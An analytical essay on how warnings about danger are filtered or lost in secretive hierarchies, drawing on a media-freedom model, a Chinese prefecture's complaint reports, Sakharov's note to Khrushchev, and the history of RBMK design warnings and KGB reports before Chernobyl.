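A ruler who distrusts his officials can send the secret police to watch them, or let journalists do it. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) models this choice. The ruler needs his officials to do their jobs, but he has no elections or independent courts to show him which ones are failing. A secret service reports only to him, but it can collude with the officials it watches, and preventing this is expensive. Free media collect information from many people, which makes collusion harder. But they also inform citizens, who may discover that they share a grievance and act together against him.

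The ruler's choice then depends on how badly he needs competent officials. Oil revenue keeps arriving even when his administration is poor, so a ruler who has it gains less from a free press and has good reason to fear one. A ruler without oil depends on a working economy and may put up with some criticism to get it. An earlier draft, *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, describes this as a dynamic model, in which the ruler considers what may happen to him later.

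Egorov and his co-authors tested the prediction on data from many countries over time. They controlled for permanent differences between countries, such as geography and colonial past, and for income, democracy, country size and the size of government. Media were less free in oil-rich economies, and the effect was especially strong in non-democracies.

The finding is indirect evidence, because the data measure how free the press was, not what rulers learned from it. But it fits poorly with Dimitrov's view that public channels are mainly for display and that rulers get their real information in private. If a secret service told rulers everything they needed to know, the rulers would have little reason to tolerate an annoying newspaper, whether or not they had oil. Some may tolerate one for other reasons, such as pleasing foreign lenders, which a poor country has to do more often than an oil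 exporter.

A ruler with a secret weapon or AI program faces a harder choice than the ruler in the model. He badly needs competent engineers, so he has reason to want frank reporting about them. But foreign rivals also read the newspapers, so a free press exposes the program's secrets as well as endangering him. He may choose the secret service for the sake of secrecy, regardless of how good its information is.

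### What one prefecture kept to itself

Researchers rarely see filtering directly, because an archive normally holds what an office received but not what people below it kept back. A leak in December 2014 let them see both. It contained emails from the Communist Party's propaganda department in a prefecture, the tier of government between a province and a county, in south central China. The department read online complaints about local government and wrote reports on those that had made people angry. It emailed some of these reports to the provincial propaganda department and circulated others only within the prefecture.

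*Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) compares the complaints received by a department in a place it calls J. Prefecture with those the department sent to the province. The paper concentrates on January to November 2014, the period with the most emails, and identifies 319 reports containing 1,412 distinct complaints. The department sent 590 of these complaints, or about 42%, to the province. For complaints of wrongdoing, such as embezzlement, illegal land seizures and violence, the share sent depended on whom the complaint accused.

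| Accused of wrongdoing | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Counties with ties to the prefecture's leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

A county counted as having ties to the prefecture's top party committee if at least two committee members had been born or had worked there. Provincial officials received a complaint that a police chief in one county had led staff in torturing suspects. They did not receive a complaint that officers in another county had beaten citizens for fun outside a building where officials were holding a conference.

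Pan and Chen controlled for other explanations, such as how common the subject was, whether the writer had first-hand experience, and whether the province would have to solve the problem. A complaint that accused the prefecture was still about 21 percentage points less likely to be passed up. Complaints that affected many people were 46 percentage points less likely to be passed up than those about one person or household, and the angriest complaints were less likely to be passed up than the mildest. These last two results call for some caution, because 95% of the complaints concerned groups and the program that graded their tone was trained on Chinese film reviews. But their direction is worrying for anyone who hopes that serious matters reach the top.

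The department did this mainly by leaving things out, so the province could get a false picture even if everything it received was genuine. Omission is also safer than forgery, because an office that sends regular reports formally meets its duties, and an inspector can't ask about a missing complaint without knowing it exists. The department also had a strong motive, because the prefecture's party leaders decided whether its head was promoted. The provincial department it reported to had less influence over his career.

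Most of the hidden complaints were still online, because the prefecture could delete posts only from websites it managed and most complaints were on others. Provincial officials could in principle have read them, but provinces relied mainly on reports from lower levels of government, and searching took time. Pan and Chen cite an estimate that identifying three years of strikes from the relevant posts on Weibo, China's large microblogging site, would take one person about a year, or 2,080 hours.

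This evidence comes from one prefecture, and nobody has proved that the emails are genuine, although their number and complexity make a forgery unlikely. The emails also don't show what officials told the province by phone or over dinner. Pan and Chen argue that this gap strengthens their finding, because an office would have little reason to hide things in emails if its superiors already knew them. That is a fair point, but the superiors may have known and not minded. Pan and Chen acknowledge that a superior may prefer not to know, so that he can plead innocence if a scandal breaks. In 2016 the prefecture's party secretary was promoted to the province's top committee.

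The pattern may be common, since 45 of 54 randomly sampled Chinese prefectures had the same career incentives as J. Prefecture, with ambitious leaders under provincial superiors who had already reached a senior rank. Pan and Chen also cite a study by Kung and Chen, which found that during the Great Leap Forward the more ambitious provincial leaders were more likely to falsify grain figures, and that more people then died in the famine. Local officials have had similar reasons to hold back news of disease.

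A technical flaw may be less likely to be hidden than a corrupt land deal, but it is harder for outsiders to discover. The flaw may not be anyone's fault, in which case the prefecture's main reason for hiding bad news disappears. However, citizens can see a land seizure and complain about it online, and they can't do that with a flaw in a classified reactor or an unreleased AI model. In J. Prefecture the news was still available outside the internal channel, which would not be the case for a secret program.

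### Sakharov's note

A scientist with enough prestige can skip the hierarchy. Andrei Sakharov, one of the chief designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had worked out how test explosions harmed people far away. von Hippel (2017) explains that neutrons from a hydrogen bomb turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a long-lived radioactive form of carbon, and that Sakharov feared it would cause genetic damage. His memoirs, quoted on the biographical website sakharov.space, give his estimate that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere caused 10,000 deaths, spread over future generations.

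The Soviet Union and the United States had both stopped nuclear testing in the late 1950s. In July 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called a special meeting at the Kremlin and announced that Soviet tests would resume. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, only Sakharov openly objected. He wrote Khrushchev a note during the meeting, arguing that new tests would bring little technical benefit and damage international security.

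Khrushchev answered Sakharov in front of the other guests. According to von Hippel, he said the tests had to show the Americans that the Soviet Union could not be intimidated. He added that he would "be a jellyfish" and no head of government if he listened to people like Sakharov. The tests went ahead, with Sakharov working on them. On 30 October the Soviet Union set off a bomb of about 50 megatons, the most powerful in history, which Sakharov estimated would cause half a million deaths.

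Sakharov delivered this warning directly to someone in the same room, so no one in between could soften it. He also suffered little for it. He stayed at the weapons installation until July 1968, when, according to sakharov.space, the authorities declared him politically unreliable and removed him. By then his essay on war and intellectual freedom had appeared abroad, so he lost his post after speaking outside the program, seven years after his internal warning.

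But Sakharov's colleagues at the meeting, who were less famous and easier to replace, also heard the answer. Each could now better estimate R, the penalty for telling Khrushchev something he did not want to hear. Nobody knows how many of them had agreed with Sakharov before he wrote the note, and after that evening Khrushchev was less likely to find out.

The Atomic Heritage Foundation gives a more favorable account of Khrushchev. It holds that Sakharov's concern influenced him and other Soviet officials and contributed to the decision to sign the 1963 treaty that ended American, British and Soviet tests above ground. That is possible, but both superpowers also had other reasons to sign. The Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war, and the treaty let them go on testing underground.

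### When a promise to reward candour is believable

A leader who knows that his staff shade their reports can reward them for honesty, as Khrushchev might have done by thanking and promoting Sakharov. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz replied to Prendergast that a firm need not choose between effort and honesty. Under an optimally designed version of what they call an integrity contract, the worker both works hard and reports her findings truthfully.

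The official's condition shows what such a promise would have to be worth. Let W be a reward that he gets if a check confirms the danger, and v the chance that it does. He now reports when

q × C + v × W > R.

For the same rare design flaw, with q at 0.025, C at 10 and R at 2, the reward has to be about 6, three times R, if the check confirms only 30% of true alarms. If the check confirms 90%, a reward of about 2 is enough. A good independent reviewer therefore reduces the reward needed for honest reporting and makes the reports more useful. The leader could avoid the problem by rewarding every alarm, confirmed or not, but he would soon get many unfounded ones.

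Whether a leader will pay officials to report honestly depends on what he wants. Avinash Dixit (2006) studied rulers whose officials reveal the true cost of a public service only if they are allowed some extra income. Dixit found that predatory rulers, who govern mainly to enrich themselves, are less willing to give up this money and accept worse public services instead. A leader who expects an accident to spare him has a similar reason not to pay for bad news.

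Officials also have to believe that a leader will still reward them after he has heard the bad news. By then, the only benefit he gets from rewarding them is that other people will be more willing to report next time. He may be angry, or he may see that the report will embarrass him. In the spring of 1957 Mao Zedong encouraged Chinese intellectuals to criticise the Communist Party. Within weeks the party began a campaign against those who had done so, and it eventually branded about 550,000 people as rightists. Anyone who remembered this had good reason to distrust the next invitation to criticise.

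A promise not to punish people for reporting bad news is easier to believe when someone other than the person offended by the news keeps it. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Pilots have used the system since 1976 and can see that colleagues who report keep their licences.

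A secret program can copy the rules for handling bad news, but its staff can't easily see whether anyone follows them. If the leader rewards an engineer for a classified warning, her colleagues may never learn that she gave one, but if he removes her for it, they will probably notice her absence and have to guess the reason. He can address this by publishing the outcomes within the program, without the technical details, or by letting a body he cannot dismiss decide on rewards. Either way, more people learn that there was something to warn about. He will also find it easier to promise a reward for news of a subordinate's mistake than for news that the program he approved is too dangerous to continue.

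## How secrecy keeps a known danger from those who need to know

Even if a leader solved these problems, so that every official in the chain was honest and could count on a reward for bad news, a warning could still fail because the person who would have understood it never saw it. One engineer may know that a valve sticks in the cold, and another that the new operating plan will chill that valve. Neither has anything alarming to report until they talk. In a compartmentalised program they may never talk, and the valve can then cause an accident.

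If a warning sign appears about once a decade at each reactor, the staff of one plant will see a single odd event and may blame it on a bad part. Someone who receives reports from ten reactors will see about one a year and start looking for a common cause. Compartmentalisation prevents that comparison. It also prevents specialists at other institutes from seeing the design and criticising it. Operators may get a rule without the reason for it, and inspectors can hardly ask for a record they don't suspect exists.

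All of this happened, to different degrees, with the RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. Chernobyl was a publicly known civilian power station, so only its faults and accidents were secret. But according to the Sakharov Foundation's *Chernobyl*, an essay for the disaster's fortieth anniversary, the reactor's developers also worked on nuclear weapons and brought the same secrecy with them. The fullest account of who knew what is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It includes the findings of a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who had moved to the nuclear regulator.

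### How shutdown rods could raise the power

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms with neutrons, and each split releases more neutrons. In the RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, and water carries off the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer, so when the water boils, the power can rise, and the extra heat then boils more water. The void coefficient measures how steam bubbles, or voids, affect the power. In an RBMK with well-used fuel it was strongly positive, meaning that more steam pushed the power up.

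Operators limited the reactor's power by lowering rods of neutron-absorbing material into channels in the core. Raising a rod would have let water fill its channel, and water also absorbs neutrons, so the designers hung graphite below most of the absorbers to displace the water. The core was seven metres high and the graphite about four and a half metres long, so a fully raised rod left 1.25 metres of water above the graphite and 1.25 metres below it.

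When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the lower column of water. For some seconds nothing replaced the water as an absorber at the bottom of the core, because the absorbing part of the rod was only entering the top. This was usually harmless, since other rods were already partly inserted and cut the power at once. It was dangerous when operators had raised nearly all the rods and the top and bottom of the core were behaving almost like two separate reactors. An emergency shutdown, which lowers all the rods together and takes 18 seconds to insert them fully, could then start a surge at the bottom, and the steam from the surge would add more power.

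The danger of this rod effect depended largely on the operating reactivity margin, the absorbing power still in the core, expressed as a number of fully effective rods. Steinberg's commission cited calculations, made after the accident, of how an emergency shutdown would act at different margins. The shutdown strongly damped the reaction with about 30 rods' worth in the core, but with seven it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds.

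### What officials learned from Leningrad

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel broke in the first RBMK reactor, at the Leningrad plant, and radioactive material escaped. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in the channel. The following May, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the weapons complex and was responsible for the reactor's design, set up a commission. The commission evidently suspected the design and wanted a shutdown system fast enough to overcome the steam effect. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the reactor's scientific manager, asked for an additional, faster shutdown system.

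A different ministry, the Ministry of Power, ran Chernobyl. According to Steinberg's commission, nobody told those in charge of operating RBMK plants the real causes of the Leningrad accident. Chernobyl's own history, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, also says that its staff knew practically nothing about it. The accident would have been instructive to them because the Leningrad crew had been running their reactor with a margin well below 15 rods, as the Chernobyl crew did eleven years later.

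Officials may have invented the manufacturing defect, or they may have believed in it and treated the design questions as a separate matter for specialists. Either way, the Chernobyl operators were missing the same information.

Fuel then failed in Chernobyl's own unit 1 on 9 September 1982. Information about the accident was classified, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive. The Wilson Center's *28 Newly Translated Documents on Chernobyl, 1973-1991* records that the Ukrainian KGB had reported it to the Central Committee of the republic's Communist Party by 15 September, within a week. Ukraine's security service later found that a KGB report on the release ended with the usual formula about measures to prevent "panic and provocative rumors", according to the Kyiv Post's *SBU releases part of classified documents about Chornobyl disaster*. Filtering hardly explains why so little changed,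 because the news reached party leaders in Kiev. The IAEA advisers concluded that the Leningrad and Chernobyl accidents together had led to very limited changes at most in the reactors or the way their crews ran them.

In 1984 the KGB told its Ukrainian branch that many specialists in Moscow also thought the RBMK reactors at Chernobyl had structural deficiencies that could cause a serious accident, according to documents published by Bird In Flight (2016). That August a KGB officer sent a summary of specialists' criticisms to the KGB office in Pripyat, the town beside the plant (Turko, 1984, *Report from Colonel M.A. Turko*). The criticism was reaching Ukraine as police intelligence. The designers would have found it harder to leave unanswered if the specialists had published it in a journal.

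### The letter of February 1984

In November and December 1983, engineers starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania measured the rod effect. Tests at Chernobyl's new unit 4, which later exploded, showed it too. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute explained in a letter how the effect might become dangerous. If a reactor dropped to half power, for instance because a turbine had gone off line, neutron-absorbing xenon would build up, forcing operators to raise more rods and distorting the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core. An emergency shutdown might then speed up the reaction. The institute thought further analysis would probably find other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods, studying such conditions properly, and meanwhile limiting how many rods operators could fully raise.

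The design institute, known as NIKIET, wrote its own letter on 2 February 1984. Secrecy shows in an English translation on the website Forgotten Chernobyl, where the institutes appear only as post-box numbers, some of which the translator could not identify, and someone has blacked out the name of a plan. But the mailing list includes the heads of the Chernobyl, Kursk, Smolensk and Ignalina plants by name, and the letter's author, the deputy head Y. M. Cherkashov, explained the water columns clearly, without playing down the physics.

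He did treat the problem as small, calling it "a known phenomenon" on which decisions had already been made. The largest surge in the tests was 0.03 β, where β is the threshold above which a chain reaction grows too fast for rods to stop it. He added that no surge had ever appeared when operators dropped all the rods together, because some were always partly inserted.

Cherkashov's letter doesn't mention steam, though. Boiling away all the water in an RBMK with well-used fuel could add about 5 β, more than a hundred times the rod effect he reported. A small surge at the bottom of the core was dangerous because it could set off this steam effect. His own institute had studied the steam effect in 1980 and found that it got worse as the margin fell, so compartmentalisation between organisations can't explain the omission. Either nobody at the institute connected the two effects, or nobody thought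 the combination likely.

His main interim proposal was to bar operators from fully raising more than 150 of the reactor's 211 rods and to keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. Steinberg's commission pointed out that this would have allowed a margin of three to five rods, when the operating rules already required 15. A critical reader from outside the institute might have noticed that the proposed limit was, on its own, weaker than an existing rule.

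It made no difference, because the limit never came into force. The designers had announced they would impose it and improve the rods, but they did neither. The IAEA advisers wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten". They also found a widespread view that the conditions in which the rod effect mattered would never arise.

### What the control room knew

Those conditions arose about two years later. On 25 April 1986 the crew of unit 4 were reducing power for a test of whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running. The controller of the Kiev power grid asked them to wait, so the reactor ran at about half power for most of the day. After midnight the power fell almost to zero, and the operators raised more rods to bring it back. A calculation made after the accident put the margin at eight rods.

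At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for a reason the commission couldn't establish. Three seconds later alarms showed the power climbing too fast, and within seconds the reactor was destroyed. The IAEA advisers were more cautious than the commission about the cause, judging that the rods were probably the decisive cause but that nobody may ever know for certain.

The operators knew that they had to shut down the reactor if the margin fell to 15 rods, but they thought the rule was there to keep the power evenly spread through the core, which is difficult in so large a reactor. Nobody had told them that the margin also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work, so they had less reason to take the limit as seriously. The designers had also given them no gauge for the margin, only a computer about 50 metres from the control desk that took several minutes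 to calculate it.

According to Chornobyl NPP, the managers of every RBMK plant knew of the rod effect before the accident, but the operators did not. This is the most precise evidence of where the warning stopped. It passed from the test engineers to the designers and then to the plant directors, but it did not reach the control room. In terms of the five-step test, people noticed the danger, reported it and passed it on quite accurately to those in authority. But the test tracks news upwards, so it can miss a failure to tell the operators, who most needed to know.

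Steinberg's commission thought the Chernobyl crew might have behaved differently if they had known the reason for the limit. But on the morning of 25 April they had already run the reactor for hours at or below it, which the commission assumed was a deliberate breach of the rule. They were used to putting production goals above everything else. Telling them the reason would probably have made them more careful, but the evidence can't show that it would have stopped them that night.

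### What an inspector could find

Soviet safety rules of 1974 required the designers to list every departure from the rules in the plant's safety report, so that the regulator could accept or reject each one. Steinberg's commission later found that the reactor had broken nine articles of those rules, yet the safety report listed no violations. Three supervisory bodies approved it in 1975. With no violations on record, nobody had to compensate for them, and an inspector who trusted the report would have concluded that the reactor met the standard.

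Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the designers' own ministry, so it was in no position to challenge them. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the ministry's immunity from outside oversight and criticism had made it self-confident and even arrogant. In December 1984 a council of senior specialists approved measures to bring the older RBMKs partly into line with the safety rules. By then the council's chairman was the director of the Kurchatov Institute, which had helped create the reactor. The expert groups that drafted the measures ignored some of the features that mattered in the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

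The IAEA advisers believed that an independent review would surely have revealed the reactor's design faults and gone a long way towards preventing the Chernobyl accident. The designers already knew about the faults, however, so an independent reviewer's main contribution might have been the power to refuse approval. Knowing about the danger achieved little without that power. Russian Life's *Chernobyl* (2016) says that inspectors at the plant reported in 1983 that the reactor type itself was dangerous and would sooner or later cause a serious accident, and nobody listened.

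Independent experts could still have found things that the designers had missed. After the Soviet Union released data on the rods and the power distribution in August 1986, analysts abroad couldn't make the official account fit the speed of the explosion. They looked for another mechanism, and the first public suggestions that the rods had raised the power apparently came from Western studies. The analysts had the great advantage over any reviewer in 1984 of knowing there had been an explosion to explain, but they took only months.

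### Money, production and bad calculation

There is a strong case that secrecy was a minor cause. The designers and the plant directors both knew of the rod effect, and neither acted. Opening the files to more people might not have helped if those who had already read them preferred to keep the electricity flowing.

Economic concerns shaped the reactor's design from the start. An early design had 212 control rods, including 68 for emergencies, with absorbers that covered the full height of the core. The final design had 179 rods, including 21 for emergencies, and most had absorbers only five metres long. (Later units, including Chernobyl 4, had 211 rods of the same design.) The reactor had a strong steam effect because its designers wanted more energy from each load of fuel. The emergency system normally reduced power gradually because the grid depended heavily on the plants and an abrupt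 shutdown would have disrupted it. In 1977 the designers proposed inserting short rods from below during an emergency, but most RBMK units, including Chernobyl 4, never received the change. Steinberg thought economics always took priority over safety. He argued that Moscow wanted nuclear power so it could export its oil and gas, and that Soviet factories could build RBMKs but not enough of the pressure vessels that the main alternative needed.

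Poor analysis also contributed. Soviet computers and codes were outdated, and the three-dimensional models needed to calculate an RBMK's behaviour became available only shortly before the accident. The designers had no calculations of the steam effect below half power. Chornobyl NPP adds that the Soviet Union spent less than a tenth as much as the United States on demonstrating that its plants were safe.

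Warnings also fail to reach the people who need them when there is no state secrecy. In September 1977, a stuck-open valve misled operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio into cutting off emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants. It had not done so by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake and part of the core melted. Openness helped American plants afterwards, because everybody could study what had gone wrong. The Soviet authorities classified technical information about Three Mile Island, according to the Sakharov Foundation, and the IAEA's director general wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on the accident's lessons.

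Money and production targets can explain why the designers put off fitting new rods, which were expensive and required shutting reactors down. They explain much less well why nobody told the operators that raising nearly all the rods could disable the emergency shutdown, since that warning would have taken one page. The warning didn't need better computers either, because the Kurchatov Institute had described the danger in 1983. After the accident, the authorities announced their main technical fixes in under a month and a half, including a higher minimum margin and keeping most of the rods 1.2 metres inside the core. By then they knew how bad the consequences could be, which the designers had never calculated.

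Secrecy may still not be what kept that page from the operators. A plant director might have withheld Cherkashov's letter from his staff because of a security rule, but he might equally have filed it as a minor technical matter because its tone was calm. A classification order barring directors from briefing their crews would settle the question, but Steinberg's commission cites none. The evidence that secrecy was the cause is stronger for the Leningrad accident, because even the people who ran the plants did not get the real explanation.

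Secrecy also made it easier for the designers to put off an expensive repair, because few people knew it was needed and most of those who did worked for the same ministry. The operators had the best reason to insist on the repair, since they would be in the building if the reactor failed, but they didn't know it was needed. A regulator with the full file and the power to close a plant could have made the delay expensive. The evidence doesn't show how much of the delay was due to secrecy and how much to thrift, because the Soviet industry never had one without the other.

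Part of the record is also missing. When Steinberg's commission began its work, the design institute and the Kurchatov Institute refused to hand over the reactor's data and the operators' logs. He got them through the deputy chairman of the Supreme Court, which held the papers from the criminal case. The Politburo had discussed the designers' errors in 1986, but Steinberg knew of its conclusions only from the newspaper. Charles Digges of the environmental group Bellona wrote long afterwards that the details of the 1975 Leningrad accident were still classified (*The curious, secretive case of the Kursk II nuclear power plant*).

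## When a warning reaches the top

Seven years before the explosion, a different warning about Chernobyl reached the Communist Party's Central Committee in Moscow. It described bad building work, with names and measurements, and took about two months to arrive from the construction site. The letters that followed have survived, so anyone can trace how officials checked the warning and how they responded.

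### Thirty days in 1979

The KGB had watched the Chernobyl site closely for years. According to *Чорнобильське досьє КҐБ* (Bazhan, Kohut and Boriak, 2020), a collection from Ukraine's security archive, it had 17 agents and 58 other informants there in the summer of 1976. Their reports sometimes helped. In 1975 they let the builders prevent probable accidents with badly concreted tanks for liquid radioactive waste. In July 1976 the local KGB office warned that starting the first reactor that December could contaminate the surrounding area. The Soviet power minister, Pyotr Neporozhny, had reportedly demanded a start that year no matter what. The reactor did not start until September 1977. Bazhan thinks the leadership probably listened to the warning, but by the KGB's own account the plant could not have been ready by December anyway.

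On 19 December 1978, as Chernobyl's second unit began supplying electricity, Captain Klochko, the KGB's district chief, reported defects in its construction. His report, *Information about Violations in the Construction of the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (Klochko, 1978), described columns up to 100 mm out of line and concrete slabs resting on 1.5 to 2 cm of beam where the design required 5 to 6 cm. The builders had also buried foundations with damaged waterproofing, so groundwater might seep in and carry radioactive material out.

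A commission formed at the KGB's suggestion had confirmed what Klochko's informants reported. Its members were planning engineers, inspectors from the building laboratory and staff of the plant, which was the builders' client. The plant's inspector had demanded repairs more than once. But two construction managers, Gora and Matveev, did nothing, and according to Klochko they often tried to hide the faults from the plant. People on the site had noticed the danger, reported it and checked it, but none of them could make the builders fix the faults.

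In January 1979 the Ukrainian KGB informed Volodymyr Shcherbytsky, the republic's party leader. He wrote on the report that Ukraine should urgently either form its own commission or send a coded telegram to Neporozhny, whose ministry in Moscow owned the plant, proposing that he form one. Shcherbytsky sent the telegram. That left Neporozhny, who had wanted the first reactor running no matter what, to choose the people who would inspect the second.

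Yuri Andropov, the KGB chairman, wrote to the Central Committee on 21 February. Andropov (1979), in *Construction Flaws at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant*, repeated many of Klochko's measurements and named Gora and Matveev. He left out the badly supported slabs, the commission that had confirmed the faults, and the managers' attempts to hide them. Klochko had warned that the structure might collapse, but Andropov wrote of "mishaps and accidents". The filtering was fairly mild, and any reader could still see that the matter was serious. But the Central Committee did not learn from this letter about the builders' concealment, which was the best reason not to let their own ministry do the checking. Andropov also asked for no action, and ended with the words "This is reported for purposes of information" (quoted from another translation of the letter, *Shortcomings in the Construction of the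 Chernobyl AEhS*).

The ministry answered the letter, although the introduction to *KGB Report on Construction Flaws at Chernobyl*, on a Michigan State University website, says the Central Committee simply filed it away. A commission under a deputy minister, F. V. Sapozhnikov, visited the site on 5 and 6 March. On 16 March another deputy minister, P. P. Falaleev, reported that the commission had found violations of the design and of construction rules. He wrote that engineers had settled on a remedy in each case, that some of the work was complete, and that the rest had a strict timetable. He also wrote that the station was running successfully and that nothing prevented its further operation.

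Falaleev's letter was about the first unit, though Andropov had written about the second. This may be a translation error, because the Russian could have referred to the plant's first stage, which comprised both units. On 23 March, 30 days after Andropov's letter, V. Frolov, who headed the Central Committee's machine-building section, wrote a note accepting the assurance. He described the complaint as being about the second unit and repeated the ministry's conclusion. His note carries the registration numbers of both letters, so he probably had them in front of him. If the mismatch was real, he either missed it or didn't think it was worth asking about.

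### What another inspector could have done

The ministry was checking its own work. The builders, the plant's managers, Sapozhnikov and Falaleev all answered to it, and its leadership controlled the repair timetable. Frolov worked outside the ministry, but nothing in the file suggests that he sent anyone to the site or asked the KGB whether it was satisfied with the answer. The KGB still had informants at the site and could easily have found out whether the repairs were happening.

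Falaleev did not deny the faults but gave the ministry's judgement that they no longer mattered, which is much harder for a party official to dispute than a measurement. The judgement may have been right, since a column 100 mm out of line can be safe if engineers recalculate the loads and strengthen the joints. In response to Andropov's letter, the ministry also set a repair timetable and ordered closer supervision at every nuclear plant under construction.

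An inspector from outside the ministry could have used the row and axis numbers in Klochko's report to find the bad columns and measure them. He could have asked the plant's inspector for his written demands and found out why the builders ignored them. To check the damaged waterproofing, which was underground, he would have had to dig up some of the foundation. Neither Falaleev's letter nor the published English text of Frolov's note, which is missing one passage, mentions the waterproofing. Yet the damage to it was the only construction fault that Andropov had linked to radioactive contamination.

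A careful inspector would not have relied on the station's successful operation either. Even the first unit had been running for only about 18 months, and bad waterproofing can take years to cause trouble. The second unit was still working up to full power, so an inspector with the authority to keep it below that level could have insisted that the builders finish the repairs first, and could have returned to check them.

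At the end of June 1979, three months after Frolov's note, the Ukrainian KGB learned that bad waterproofing had caused an emergency in the plant's water-treatment shop. According to Bazhan and his co-editors, Ukraine's Central Committee failed to respond properly. The emergency involved the same kind of fault and was a good reason to look at the second unit again, although it does not prove that the ministry had misjudged that unit, because it happened in another part of the plant.

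### The KGB's later reports

The KGB kept reporting, but others decided how much its reports mattered. In September 1982, a day after fuel failed in Chernobyl's unit 1, the KGB's Kiev chief passed on a preliminary estimate that repairs would take five days and wrote that the plant's rooms were not heavily contaminated (Vakulenko, 1982, *Report of KGB's Governance about the Emergency Stop of Chernobyl*). His superiors ordered daily monitoring. On 14 September the KGB reported high radiation in and around the reactor building, and the unit stood idle for three months.

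Two groups then studied the contamination outside the plant and disagreed about the danger, according to Tykhyy's *From Archives of VUChK-GPU-NKVD-KGB*, a summary of papers that Ukraine's security service published in 2001. Both found "hot" particles, which are tiny and intensely radioactive. The nuclear industry's commission concluded that radioactivity in the area had returned to normal by 25 October and that the population needed no protective measures. Scientists from the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences reported particles near a village five kilometres away that were hundreds of times above the permissible level, and thought they could have serious or even fatal effects. A similar report went to Shcherbytsky in November, marked top secret and personal, with a note that the situation around the plant was normal and that there was no panic.

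The Academy's scientists were independent of the nuclear industry, and they drew a more alarming conclusion from much the same evidence. But they couldn't publish it, so villagers who might have acted on the finding never heard of it.

In May 1983 Samoilov, a KGB officer in Moscow, wrote *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*, which ranked Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl as the most dangerous nuclear plants in the country. He wrote, in passages that someone underlined, that the plants' older units had no system for flooding the core in an emergency and that the RBMK's design made it practically impossible to add a protective shell.

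In July 1984 another Moscow officer interviewed an expert from the nuclear plants' research institute, who explained why pipe joints were failing at Chernobyl and Kursk. Nikifiorov (1984), in *Information about an Interview with Trusted Individual "Zh. V.A."*, records that a better joint existed at Leningrad, but the factory could not make enough of them and still meet the plan for new reactors. The expert thought quality control was weak, but he still wanted the Soviet Union to keep building RBMKs because it could not make enough of the alternative reactor. An independent engineer might have said the same, but the interview shows that a well-informed insider could report faults and also argue for tolerating them.

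The concrete around the steam equipment in the plant's unit 3 was crumbling. The walls were hotter than 160°C, though their limit was 90°C. The KGB told the plant's managers, and a commission of plant staff and engineers from Hydroproject, the institute that had designed the station, confirmed the damage. They strengthened the structure temporarily. In a KGB report of 1 March 1984, the head of the Pripyat office wrote that this had not solved the problem and that unit 4 had it too. He asked for higher authorities and competent specialists to examine the problem again, in effect asking that the final judgment not be left to the people who ran and designed the building.

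Colonel Turko's office had no engineers who could overrule the plant's managers or designers. Turko had summarised the specialists' criticisms that August, and when he asked the officers in Pripyat to find the weakest points of units 1 and 2, he told them to work with specialists. In October the KGB reported that it had officially notified the plant's managers of design faults in August and that they had not taken the necessary measures. The designers at Hydroproject had also known of the faults since unit 1, and were repeating them in units 5 and 6.

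A 2021 Euromaidan Press article, *Kremlin knew Chornobyl was an accident waiting to happen*, lists reports of trouble from 1983, 1984 and 1985 among 35 released KGB documents. The headline goes too far if it means Moscow's leaders knew of the flaw that helped destroy unit 4. Several of the warnings came from Moscow officers, but the known recipients are mostly other KGB offices and Ukrainian party bodies. The reports from 1982 to 1984 described here concern missing safety systems, failing joints and crumbling concrete. None mentions the shutdown rods, although the design institute had described the problem with them to the plant's director six months before Turko wrote.

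The KGB's informants were well placed to see a badly laid slab or a cracked wall. To find out about the rods, they would have needed a source who understood the test results and thought them alarming. The KGB therefore reported the construction faults but missed the danger from the rods. Fixing every fault that Klochko listed would not have prevented the explosion in 1986. The KGB may also look more diligent than it was because, as Tykhyy notes, the security service itself chose which papers to release.

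### The Politburo looks for someone to blame

On 3 July 1986, nearly ten weeks after the Chernobyl explosion, the Politburo met to hear why it had happened. Anatoly Chernyaev, an aide to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, took notes that summarize the meeting rather than transcribe it. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986) and a fuller Russian text of the notes show that the leaders felt their own ministries had deceived them.

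Mikhail Solomentsev, a Politburo member, asked Gennady Shasharin, the deputy power minister in charge of nuclear plants, whether he had known that the reactor was unreliable. Shasharin said yes, but that it was not down on paper. He explained that there had been great resistance, including from the Academy of Sciences and its president, Anatoly Aleksandrov, who also ran the Kurchatov Institute. But letters about the rods did exist, and directors of his own ministry's plants had received one. Shasharin also told the meeting that neither the staff nor the ministry had known the reactor could speed up as it did. He seems to have distrusted the reactor in general without ever writing that down, while his subordinates had a precise description of one of its faults on file.

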